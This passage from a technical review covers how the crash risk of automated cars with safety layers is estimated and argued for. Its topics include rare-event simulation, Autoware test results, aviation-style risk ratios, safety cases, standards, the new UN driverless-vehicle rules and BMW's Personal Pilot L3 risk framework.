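Importance splitting leaves the behaviour of other traffic unchanged. It saves the runs that come closest to a crash and continues each of them many times, with new random behaviour by the other drivers. According to *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025), the method needs a function that ranks states by how likely the rare event is from each of them. For a car, the stages might be a gap below the safe distance, then a situation that requires braking at more than 6 m/s², then an unrecoverable state. A made-up example shows the calculation:

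| Stage | Runs started | Runs that reach the stage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap below the safe distance | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Braking above 6 m/s² needed | 1,000, from the 20 saved states | 30 | 3% |
| Unrecoverable state | 1,000, from the 30 saved states | 50 | 5% |

The probability of entering an unrecoverable state is $0.02 \times 0.03 \times 0.05 = 0.00003$. We would expect only 0.09 such entries in 3,000 ordinary runs, so most tests of that size would include none.

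A crash is certain from an unrecoverable state, so the crash probability is also 0.00003. The simulation can stop when the car reaches such a state, or continue only to measure the impact speed. This shortcut works if the developers have calculated the unrecoverable states exactly for the traffic in the simulator. More often, they know only that the car has left the set of states that are recoverable in worst-case traffic, so they must multiply the probability of leaving that set by the chance that a crash follows. If that chance were 20 per cent, the crash probability would be 0.000006.

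*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) describes two versions of the method. In Fixed Effort, each stage starts from the runs that reached it, as in the table. RESTART splits a run when it moves closer to the rare event and merges the copies if they fall back. In both, efficiency depends strongly on where the stages begin, because hardly any runs cross the gap between two stages if it is too wide.

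A ranking of states can also miss differences in timing. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* deals with systems where the rare event depends on timers, which earlier automatic rankings ignored. A car that makes one decision per second has such a timer. At 30 m/s, a car that must wait 0.9 s for its next decision travels 24 m farther before it can respond than one that waits 0.1 s. A ranking based only on gap and speed would give both cars the same rank at the same gap.

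Splitting suits crashes that build up gradually, such as those caused by following too closely and then braking too late. It helps less when a load falls off a lorry and the car goes from safe to unrecoverable in a single step, because there is no intermediate state to save. Importance sampling can directly make falling loads more common in the tests.

### What driving applications have achieved

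*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) applies importance sampling to whole traffic scenes. The simulated vehicles mostly drive normally but learn when to make a dangerous move. Feng, Yan and colleagues report that this greatly reduces the number of test miles needed without biasing the result.

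*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version to test Autoware, the open-source driving system. At each dangerous moment, the simulator selects the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and raises the probability of its riskiest moves. From about 3,500 laps of a simulated urban test site with junctions and roundabouts, the paper estimates $3.01\times10^{-3}$ crashes per mile, or about one every 330 miles. That is about 1,000 times the human rate used for comparison.

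They report a speed-up of "orders of magnitude" over ordinary simulation but give no exact figure for this test. Their main check compares the crash rate of simulated human drivers in ordinary simulation, $2.93\times10^{-6}$ per mile, with the rate in Michigan crash data, $3.00\times10^{-6}$. The agreement is encouraging but is not independent evidence, because the method adjusts how often simulated drivers make mistakes until the crashes match real statistics.

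It also doesn't test the reweighted figure for Autoware, and the published results include no ordinary simulation of Autoware to compare it with. That comparison would be feasible because Autoware crashed so often. About 33,000 ordinary simulated miles should produce 100 crashes, enough to check the estimate to within roughly 20 per cent. For a system that crashes as rarely as a human driver, the same check would take more than 30 million miles.

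*TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator, gave an earlier estimate of $4.16\times10^{-3}$ crashes per mile for Autoware, about 2,000 times the human rate. The later estimate halves this ratio, mostly because it uses a higher human benchmark of 3.00 crashes per million miles instead of 1.86. In both tests, Autoware received the exact positions of other vehicles, so neither estimate includes crashes caused by poor perception.

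Dietrich and colleagues ran a more complete check on a smaller problem directly relevant to safety layers. They calculated a recoverable set for a car following another, assuming the following car could brake at 8 m/s², then simulated that car with braking of only 3 m/s². In 100 million ordinary simulations with starting states spread evenly over the set, 0.845 per cent ended in a crash. With ten times as many runs, the gap between the importance-sampling bound and this value shrank by a factor of almost ten, compared with about three for the bound from ordinary simulation.

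The crashes came from a small region near the edge of the set. A safety layer that steps in as late as possible lets the agent drive up to that edge, so a real car might be near it more often than evenly spread starting states are. Its crash probability could then be higher than 0.845 per cent.

The improvement was smaller in a second test, which simulated a drone that had to stay within a range of heights. After a million runs, importance sampling gave an upper limit of 1.38 per cent and ordinary simulation gave 1.43 per cent. The true value was about 1.37 per cent. The region that importance sampling had learned to search didn't contain all the failures.

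### Finding failures without estimating their rate

Many testing methods aim only to make the system fail. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) lists several kinds, including methods that optimise other drivers' movements until they cause a collision, generative models steered towards dangerous scenarios, and language models that write collision paths. Engineers can replay the resulting crashes and fix the faults. But they can learn little from the number of crashes about how often the car would crash on the road, unless the method records how much more likely it made each event.

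In *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025), for example, a higher collision rate counts as a success for the scenario generator. The highway-env agents trained to crash serve a similar purpose.

A search for failures can be useful even when it doesn't produce a crash rate. While testing Autoware, Liu and colleagues found that it sometimes became stuck in a roundabout after replanning its path around another vehicle. The developers fixed the fault. The tests also showed that when Autoware had right of way, it didn't slow down for an aggressive driver until that driver had entered its path. This led to several crashes that earlier braking might have prevented.

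Liu and colleagues also tested Autoware on 14 driving skills, each marked pass or fail, and it passed six. It hit pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk in 79 per cent of runs. The test deliberately includes many difficult cases, so this figure does not estimate how often Autoware would hit such pedestrians in a city. For each skill, the test leaves out situations where a collision is unavoidable. That is fair when judging competence, but it means the results exclude crashes that happen when a car has no safe action left.

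The test's "95 per cent confidence" also differs from the confidence in a crash-rate bound. Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones, and in their example they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. Autoware passed all 36 cases in which another car cut in. If those cases had been random encounters, the zero-crash formula would give an upper bound of 8 per cent on the crash probability.

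### The risk ratio from aviation

Airliners carry collision-avoidance systems that tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Such a system can fail to prevent a collision, and it can also cause one by sending an aircraft into another's path. To measure both effects, engineers simulate the same encounters with and without the system. The risk ratio is the collision risk with the system divided by the risk without it:

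$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{collision with the system})}{P(\text{collision without it})}.$$

A ratio below 1 means that the system reduces the risk overall. Engineers then divide it into two parts. The unresolved part covers encounters that end in a collision with or without the system, and the induced part covers those that end in a collision only with it. A hypothetical set of 10,000 encounters shows the split:

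| | Collision with the system | No collision with the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Collision without it** | 20 (unresolved) | 80 (prevented) |
| **No collision without it** | 5 (induced) | 9,895 |

The risk ratio is $(20+5)/100 = 0.25$, made up of 0.20 unresolved and 0.05 induced. If 5 collisions were unresolved and 20 induced, the ratio would be the same, but the engineers would need to stop the system from giving harmful instructions instead of making it act sooner.

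Driving studies already contain the figures for an overall ratio. On three lanes, the ordinary agent of Bombarda and colleagues crashed 10 times in 100 runs without the layer and never in 100 runs with it. The observed ratio is 0, but it has an upper limit. If the true ratio is $r$ and crashes are rare, each of the 10 crashes had a probability of $1/(1+r)$ of falling in the runs without the layer. All 10 did, so the 95 per cent upper limit follows from

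$$\left(\frac{1}{1+r}\right)^{10} = 0.05, \qquad r \approx 0.35.$$

The layer may therefore have left up to about a third of the original risk.

For the main merging agent of Li and colleagues, the ratio is 1. The layer may have had no effect on collisions, or it may have caused as many as it prevented. The published totals are consistent with either. The PARTS study of automatic emergency braking gives a ratio of about 0.51 for crashes into the vehicle ahead, but it leaves out crashes in which the equipped vehicle is hit from behind, and many induced crashes would be of this kind.

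To split the ratio for a driving safety layer, researchers would have to simulate every encounter twice, once with the layer on and once with it off. Both runs should start from the same state and use the same random choices for the other drivers. Those drivers must react to the layer's braking, but no faster than real drivers would. Replayed traffic would produce false induced crashes because it doesn't react to the braking. Simulated drivers in highway-env react almost instantly, which would hide some crashes that the layer would induce in real traffic.

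The researchers also have to decide which crashes to count. Liu and colleagues argue that a safety assessment must consider whether hard braking could cause a following vehicle to rear-end the car. A thorough count would also include a crash between two other vehicles when one of them swerves to avoid the braking car.

The ratio also depends on the agent. If an agent learned to rely on the layer in training, as those of Krasowski, Wang and Althoff did, it crashes often without the layer, and dividing by that high crash rate can make even a poor layer look effective. Developers should report the crash rate with the layer as well as the ratio, and say how they trained the agent.

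Induced crashes may need the most simulations because they can begin in harmless traffic. Suppose the car without the layer crashes in one in 10,000 encounters, and the developers want to show that induced crashes add no more than 5 per cent to that risk. They would have to rule out a probability above 0.000005 per encounter, which takes about 600,000 pairs of simulations without an induced crash. Importance sampling could reduce that number, but making other drivers brake hard or cut in more often would mainly produce unresolved crashes. To find induced crashes, the developers would have to simulate more false detections with inattentive drivers close behind.

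## Putting the evidence into a safety case

Proofs, probability models, tests and road data each provide part of the evidence on how often a car with a safety layer will still crash. A safety case combines them into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the contents of a safety case as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. Because the steps are written out, an assessor can challenge one without having to accept or reject the whole argument.

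### The argument for one safety layer

Take a layer that can brake or change lane for a car on a motorway. Its developers claim that crashes with serious injuries will stay below a stated rate, and they support this with three narrower claims:

| Claim | Main evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The layer acts correctly inside stated conditions | A proof, a comparison of the software with the proof, measured response time and braking | The real car responds more slowly than the proof assumes |
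| The car rarely leaves those conditions | Road data on other drivers, sensor tests, bounds from probability models | A kind of event that nobody counted |
| Harm is limited when it does | Simulated impact speeds, injury statistics | Faster impacts than the simulation produced |

No single kind of evidence can support all three. A proof gives no information about how often loads fall off lorries, and a few thousand test runs can't confirm a rate of one crash per million hours.

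The proof and the road data must also use the same limits. If the proof covers leaders that brake at up to 8 m/s², the road data must show how often leaders brake harder than that. A published rate of "harsh braking" that counts everything above 4 m/s² does not show this, because it includes braking that the proof already covers.

### From unrecoverable states to residual risk

Leaving the stated conditions doesn't always lead to a crash. A driver may cut in too close and then simply drive on. For each way $i$ of leaving the conditions, let $\lambda_i$ be how often it happens, $u_i$ the share of cases in which the car then enters an unrecoverable state, and $s_i$ the probability that the resulting crash seriously injures someone. The rate of serious-injury crashes is

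$$R = \sum_i \lambda_i\,u_i\,s_i.$$

The numbers in this table are invented to show the calculation:

| How the car leaves the conditions | Times per million hours | Share that become unrecoverable | Serious injury per crash | Serious-injury crashes per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A load falls inside the stopping distance | 10 | 20% | 2% | 0.04 |
| A driver cuts in too close | 100 | 5% | 1% | 0.05 |
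| The sensors detect a stationary vehicle late | 5 | 10% | 30% | 0.15 |
| The layer brakes for a false detection | 300 | 1% | 1% | 0.03 |
| Total | 415 | | | 0.27 |

The car enters an unrecoverable state, and so crashes, 10.5 times per million hours. Late detection causes fewer than one in 20 of these crashes but more than half of those with serious injuries, because the car hits the obstacle at high speed. Halving the number of close cut-ins would prevent ten times as many crashes as halving the number of late detections, so a developer who tracked only the crash count would work on cut-ins first. But halving late detections would prevent three times as many serious-injury crashes.

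### Hazards without a faulty part

Under ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics, engineers start from a specification and analyse what happens if the car deviates from it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) uses potholes to show what this misses. If the specification doesn't require the car to slow down for a bad road surface, driving into a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, so nobody has to analyse it.

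ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind, which arise even when every part works as designed. Under the standard, developers should find the situations in which the car's perception or decisions become dangerous, and check that the specified behaviour is itself safe. The crash outside the layer's view that Bombarda and colleagues recorded is an example of such a hazard, because the car's data and the layer's rules were both as specified.

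For cars that drive without constant human supervision, ISO 21448 suggests dividing a risk limit for the whole vehicle into limits for its components. Werling and colleagues object that the standard is vague about how to do this and merely mentions the statistical methods they consider essential. Their own framework supplies those methods, so they have an interest in this criticism.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, deals with the same hazards through the safety case. It gives developers a long list of hazards and common mistakes to address in their argument and calls for an independent assessment, but it prescribes no particular tests and sets no pass mark. Under either standard, developers have to consider situations where no action passes the layer's check, even if no component has failed.

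### What counts as safe enough

A calculated risk needs a limit to compare it with. The criterion that Werling and colleagues use is a positive risk balance, which means that switching the system on reduces harm on average. For each level of injury, they require

$$k \cdot \lambda_{\text{system}} < \lambda_{\text{human}},$$

where the two rates count injuries per hour of driving and $k$ is a safety factor greater than 1.

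Regulators tend to ask for the absence of unreasonable risk. The EU regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to show this in the relevant scenarios and throughout the system's lifetime. A third criterion compares the car with a competent and careful driver, who crashes less often than the average driver.

One car can pass one of these tests and fail another. The rates below, also invented, are serious-injury crashes per million hours:

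| Situation | Average driver | Careful driver | Automated car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following other traffic | 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.02 |
| Stationary obstacle at night | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.21 | 0.055 | 0.07 |

The automated car causes a third as much harm as the average driver, so it has a positive risk balance even with a safety factor of 2. It is still slightly worse overall than a careful driver. At night, it hits stationary obstacles five times as often as the average driver, and an assessor could justifiably call that risk unreasonable, especially if driving more slowly at night would remove most of it. An overall comparison with human drivers is not enough, because good results in common situations can hide a serious weakness in a rare one.

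The criteria also differ in how they treat unavoidable crashes. If a load falls 80 m ahead and a careful driver would have hit it too, the crash doesn't count against the system in a comparison with that driver, but it is still included in a count of all injuries. Werling and colleagues exclude collisions that other road users cause by misconduct and that the system cannot prevent. For a fair comparison, the human crash rate has to exclude the same kind of collision.

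### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules have two versions with a shared technical basis. According to Inside Global Tech, the UN Regulation binds countries that apply it, such as Japan, South Korea and the members of the EU, and those countries recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to make it national law.

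The binding version, draft Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) issued formal notice of it on 30 July, and countries have six months from then to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027.

Both versions require a safety case and an audited safety management system, which is the manufacturer's organisation for finding and handling risks. They rely more on these and on monitoring after release than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page that tracks the proposal. This suits systems that face more kinds of dangerous situations than a short list of tests could cover. It also makes the outcome depend on how well the authority can judge a long technical argument.

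Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) summarises the draft's central principle as a combination of two of the criteria, freedom from unreasonable risk and performance at least equal to that of a competent and careful driver. Guidance on how to measure that driver was still under revision in September 2026. A proposed text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls the driver a general comparator, leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it, and does not presume that any approach is better. A British proposal of May 2026 mentions two approaches, one based on reference drivers and one on behaviour. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same requirement with different driver models, and as the road evidence showed, the choice of model can decide whether a crash counts as avoidable.

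### The framework behind BMW's traffic-jam system

Werling and colleagues, from BMW, two engineering consultancies and the Technical University of Munich, describe the method behind the approval of BMW's Personal Pilot L3. This system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. A planner designed for comfort normally controls the car, while a safety layer runs three separate checks, based on camera, radar and lidar, that compare the car's distance to obstacles with a safe distance. If at least two checks find the distance too short, the car switches to a fallback manoeuvre.

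The vote greatly reduces the amount of testing needed, provided that the sensors fail independently. In one example, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. Zero misses do not show that a sensor never fails, so the framework estimates each failure probability as

$$\hat p = \frac{\text{failures} + 1}{\text{trials} + 2},$$

which gives about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. The probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is then about 0.000011. To reach that estimate by testing the complete system as a black box, developers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, or 100 times as many.

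A longer example follows one hazard from start to finish. The vehicle ahead steers around a car that has stopped between two lanes, and the automated car must brake for it. Fleet data put this at once every 50 hours. Werling and colleagues estimate the risk as follows:

1. Experts list what might affect how early each sensor detects the obstacle, and track tests show which factors matter.
2. A Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities influence which, links those factors to detection, braking, impact speed and injury. Fleet data, track tests and accident statistics supply the probabilities.
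3. A computer draws 100,000 random encounters from the network. In each, it calculates when the second of the three sensors triggers the brakes, how fast the car hits the obstacle, if at all, and how likely a severe injury is.
4. The average over all encounters, multiplied by how often the situation occurs, gives the rate of severe injuries.

The track tests need careful design. In a demonstration with artificial data, the angle of the stopped car affected detection only at high speed. Varying one factor at a time tested the angle only at low speed, so it missed the effect in 100 runs. Testing every combination of four factors revealed the effect in 96 runs.

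The simulation gave about 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours from this hazard alone. The risk budget for all hazards together, which Werling and colleagues took from an invented record of human driving, was 0.15. A sensitivity analysis showed that the car's speed contributed most to the risk and that more precise braking would have helped little. Reacting sooner would have required less filtering of the sensor signals and so caused more false braking, and a lower top speed would have made the system unavailable too often. The designers instead limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it, because the fleet data suggested that cars stop between lanes when the next lane is congested. This limit is meant to meet the risk budget, but the paper gives no new estimate of the risk.

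The simulation result's margin of about 0.2 per million hours covers only random variation between simulations, and only if they include enough sensor failures. If two sensors fail together with probability 0.000011 per encounter, 100,000 encounters contain only about one such case, even though that case may produce the worst crash.

The framework shows that developers can trace an injury rate back to its causes and use it to change a design, and that a system developed this way can win approval. Outsiders can't use it to check how safe BMW's car is, because the published numbers are illustrative. The approval also doesn't carry over to fast traffic. With a 1 s response and the example's braking of 7 m/s², a car needs about 37 m to stop from 60 km/h and 94 m from 108 km/h (30 m/s).

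Much also depends on expert judgement. Specialists draw up the list of hazards, and Werling and colleagues know of no method that can guarantee it is complete. Specialists also propose the factors to test and decide which quantities in the network are independent. The simulation leaves out programming errors because there is no widely accepted way to estimate their probability. The framework relies on the development practices in ISO 26262 for those errors.

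### When failures happen together

An agent and its safety layer often use the same sensor data, so multiplying their failure rates can understate the risk. If the camera fails to recognise a stationary lorry, the agent keeps its speed, and the layer allows this because the lorry is missing from its data too. If an agent makes a dangerous choice once in 1,000 hours and the layer misses one dangerous choice in 1,000, multiplying gives one missed dangerous choice in a million hours, but the actual rate could be higher because the two can fail together.

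Suppose that only one in 100 of the agent's dangerous choices comes from a sensor error that also misleads the layer. The rate becomes

$$0.001 \times (0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.001) \approx 0.000011 \text{ per hour},$$

or 11 times per million hours instead of once. Making the layer's own logic perfect would only reduce this to 10.

Separate sensors help less than their individual records suggest, because the same conditions can impair all of them. Suppose each of three sensors misses 0.2 per cent of obstacles. If the misses are independent, at least two sensors miss the same obstacle about 12 times in a million. Now suppose the sensors miss obstacles only in certain conditions, such as heavy spray, which occur in one encounter out of 100, and that each sensor then misses 20 per cent of obstacles, independently of the others. Each sensor still misses 0.2 per cent overall, but two or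 more miss the same obstacle about 1,040 times in a million, nearly 90 times as often.

Werling and colleagues describe several causes of dependence between failures. Radar and lidar can both have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from its background. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop, so late detection and weak braking tend to coincide. A backup can also fail for the same reason as the system it replaces. For example, if a car loses steering control on a slippery road, a plan to stop it by braking may fail too.

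Designers use different types of sensor, train each sensor's software on separate data, and measure performance within each hazardous situation instead of averaging over all driving. They also put shared causes such as rain into the network. These steps reduce the dependence between failures but can't remove it. All three sensor checks also act through the same brakes, so ice can make all three ineffective even if every sensor works. The standard formulas for dependent failures need an estimate of how often failures coincide, but coinciding failures are too rare to provide much data. Until there is good evidence of independence, a safety case should assume that a substantial share of failures have a common cause, even though this makes the calculated risk much higher.

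### Lowering the risk and revising the estimate

Driving more slowly reduces the number of unrecoverable states and the harm they cause. Suppose a car detects a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead, responds after 1 s and brakes at 8 m/s². From 30 m/s, it hits the vehicle at 27 m/s. From 20 m/s, it hits at 9 m/s, with about a ninth of the impact energy. From 15 m/s, it stops in time.

Developers can also restrict where the system operates. The original version of UN Regulation No. 157, in the copy hosted by MarkLines, limited lane-keeping systems to speeds of up to 60 km/h and to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. Such limits remove whole groups of hazards from the safety case. But human drivers may also crash less on these roads, which can make a positive risk balance harder to achieve.

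Every restriction must leave the system a safe action. In one example from Werling and colleagues, the system hands over to the driver when it rains and stops in its lane if the driver doesn't respond. Stopping in the lane is much safer in a traffic jam than in fast traffic. Another of their examples leaves out automatic lane changes. This prevents bad lane changes but also removes swerving from the action set, so some recoverable states at motorway speeds would become unrecoverable.

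For some hazards, developers may accept the risk without adding protection. Werling and colleagues do so for a tree that falls between the car and the vehicle ahead. They estimate that this hazard would cause 0.0006 severe injuries per million hours even if the car didn't react at all, which is 0.4 per cent of the limit in their example.

After release, the developers can check these estimates against real driving. The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their systems and report significant safety events. Crashes alone provide too little information, so it helps to count the events that come before them. In the first table of this section, the sensors detect a stationary vehicle late 5 times per million hours. In 2 million hours, a fleet should record 10 such events. If it records 25, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the framework's formula for rates gives

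$$\hat\lambda = \frac{25 + 1}{2\ \text{million hours}} = 13 \text{ per million hours}.$$

If the same share of late detections become unrecoverable, the estimated rate of serious-injury crashes from late detection rises from 0.15 to 0.39 per million hours, and the total rises from 0.27 to 0.51. The developers could hardly have detected this from the crash count, because they would have expected one crash from late detection in that time, and the higher rate would produce only two or three.

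The count also has to include events that the car did not detect. If the sensors never detect a vehicle and the car happens not to hit it, the car's log contains no late detection. Developers can find some of these cases by comparing data from different sensors or by checking recordings afterwards.

If the estimate exceeds the limit, the manufacturer can lower the speed, narrow the operating conditions or switch the system off until engineers fix the fault. Werling and colleagues say that BMW has a team working around the clock to review every emergency stop manoeuvre in its fleet, and that it uses set criteria to decide when to shut the system down on a stretch of road where such stops cluster. They report that the system has stayed within expected limits, but they publish no figures.
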